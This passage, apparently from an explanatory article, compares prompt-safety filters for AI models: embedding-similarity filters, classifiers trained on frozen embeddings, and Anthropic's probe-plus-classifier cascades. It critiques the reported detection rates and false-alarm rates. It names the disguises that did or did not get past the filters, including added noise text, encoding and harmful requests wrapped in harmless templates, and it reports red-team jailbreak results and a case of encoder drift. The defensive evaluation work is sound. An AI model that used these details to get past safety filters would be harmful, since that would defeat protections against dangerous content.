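
With the default threshold, the system flagged 94% to 99% of the harmful prompts in four collections, yet 14% to 20% of the prompts still produced images that a safety checker classified as harmful. On three of the collections it missed at most 2% of the prompts, so most of the failures there must have come from the blurring. The search takes milliseconds, but locating the parts to blur requires generating an image and repeatedly re-examining it.

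Some of the paper's results conflict, so it supports the general design better than it does any particular error rate. On what appears to be the same set of adversarial prompts, the full system removed 99.5% of detected nudity in one test and 92.8% in another. Blocking flagged prompts outright removed only 74.5%, although the system flagged 99% of such adversarial prompts. The formula also implies that raising the threshold should flag more prompts, but the reported flag rates fall.

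Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many harmless prompts the system flagged, though they show that images for ordinary captions matched their text almost as well as before.

### A trained classifier on frozen embeddings

The next step is to keep the encoder but replace the distance calculation with a trained classifier. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) embeds each prompt as 384 numbers and compares seven kinds of classifier trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts. Each classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, and the filter blocks the prompt if that is at least 0.25.

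One of the seven, k-nearest neighbours, judges a prompt by the five closest labelled examples, so it works much like a similarity filter with both deny and allow lists. It caught 86.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 94.7% for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, using the same embeddings. Part of that gap comes from where the threshold fell, since the nearest-neighbour method also raised fewer false alarms. Their AUROCs were closer, at 0.969 and 0.984.

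The distance method wasn't faster either. Computing the embedding took 35 milliseconds, and the fastest classifiers added less than 3. In the full pipeline, the nearest-neighbour version averaged 71 milliseconds and logistic regression 49. An operator with thousands of labelled examples on both sides has little reason to choose distance for its speed, though one with only ten examples may have no better option than distance.

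The best classifier caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took about 45 milliseconds. The abstract gives 37.6 milliseconds alongside the 95.9%, but that time belongs to a different classifier. The best classifier's reported precision and accuracy imply that it flagged 5% to 6% of benign prompts. Yet Ahmed and colleagues also state that none of the 2,000 benign test prompts scored above 0.03, in which case a threshold of 0.25 would have flagged none of them.

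The filter caught all 60 disguised requests that had meaningless text added, and all 100 encoded ones after a preprocessing step decoded them. At the normal threshold, it caught none of the 60 prompts that placed a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60, supposedly without any false alarms, but that claim depends on the doubtful benign scores.

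The harmful and benign prompts also came from different collections, as in many of the tests of T3, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

### Full trained classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes according to a "constitution", a set of rules describing what is and isn't allowed. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

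That version judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced its two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to recognise. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced that classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. The probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the final score is

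0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The compute formula shows why the probe helped so much. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the main classifier's. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the reported figures. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of about 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.0.

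To test each system, people looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a weakness is serious if the strategy worked on more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Live requests refused |
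|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found one serious weakness in the last system during an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. That is impressive, but one weakness is too few for a precise comparison. Even if the last system had been as weak as the first, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the official testing programme also used considerable effort and automated tools to find strategies that worked against the third system on all the questions.

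Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but it is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. Even 0.05% is five times the base rate in the earlier example, where 1 request in 10,000 is forbidden. If the system caught every forbidden request, only a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

In API7's test, similarity thresholds that flagged no more than 5% of harmless texts, close to the probe's 5.5%, caught 47% to 89% of forbidden attempts. If a similarity filter replaced the probe, the rest would never reach the second check. The comparison is a little unfair to the similarity filters, because many of API7's harmless texts were on related topics and live traffic would contain fewer of them. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which a company renting a model from a supplier normally doesn't have, though it can still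 use an encoder.

The four systems faced quite different tests.

| System | New wordings | Safety-adjacent inputs | Testers who adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Synonyms and optimised text | Safe versions of unsafe prompts | None; the optimised text targeted only the encoder |
| Disciplined Diffusion | Published attack prompts | One example, otherwise ordinary captions | None |
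| Reflex-Guard | Three kinds of disguise, and some reworded prompts in the main test | Some sensitive questions, with no separate error rate | None |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Whatever the testers invented | Harmless scientific requests, with no published error rate | About 1,700 hours |

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design for newer models. SC Media reported in June 2026 that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards first screen the model's activations and then use a classifier for the final decision. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's classifiers would still block some harmless requests out of caution, though fewer than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes an application process. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is more heavily guarded, and organisations doing legitimate biomedical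 or security work can apply to use Mythos instead. The recipe assistant could likewise give the peanut brittle recipe to bakers who register.

### What to measure before deployment

An operator should first test the filter on a forbidden category that is missing from its stored examples. If a policy has seven categories, the operator can store examples from six, run texts from the seventh, and repeat this for each category. A deny filter will probably do badly, but the result shows how much the filter depends on somebody having thought of the category. Liu and colleagues instead tested new concepts after adding them to the list, which measures how easily the filter can be extended.

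Testing a filter for false alarms requires matched pairs of requests, such as one for peanut butter cookies and one for the sunflower-seed version. The most useful figure is the share of pairs in which the filter blocks the forbidden request and passes the permitted one. A filter that always treats both requests the same way scores zero on this measure, even though half of its individual decisions are right.

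The operator also needs many permitted prompts from ordinary traffic. If a filter flags none of 2,000 permitted prompts, the operator can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.15%. At that rate, if 1 prompt in 10,000 is forbidden and the filter catches 95% of those, only 6% of alarms would be correct. To show with the same confidence that at least half would be correct, the operator would need to test more than 31,000 permitted prompts without a false alarm.

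All of these measurements are no longer valid once the encoder changes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a classifier on frozen embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

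However, the noise was much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but they added noise of that size to each of the 896 coordinates. Its total length is therefore about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60, which turns an embedding by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when every embedding moved in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a move adds the same amount to every linear score and should leave the order of the scores almost unchanged. The study shows that confidence can be misleading, but it doesn't measure how much damage a real update does.

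An operator can check whether the encoder has changed, without any labels, by saving the embeddings of a few hundred fixed texts beforehand and embedding the same texts again afterwards. If nothing relevant has changed, each text's old and new embeddings will have a similarity of almost exactly 1. If they differ, an operator who kept the example texts can easily rebuild a distance filter, because the new encoder can embed them in seconds, but must measure the threshold again. An operator who rents a guardrail should repeat the tests on a schedule, since the supplier can retune it without announcing a new model.

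For a public service, the operator should also pay people to get forbidden requests past the filter, give them the same feedback that users receive, and record how long the first success takes.
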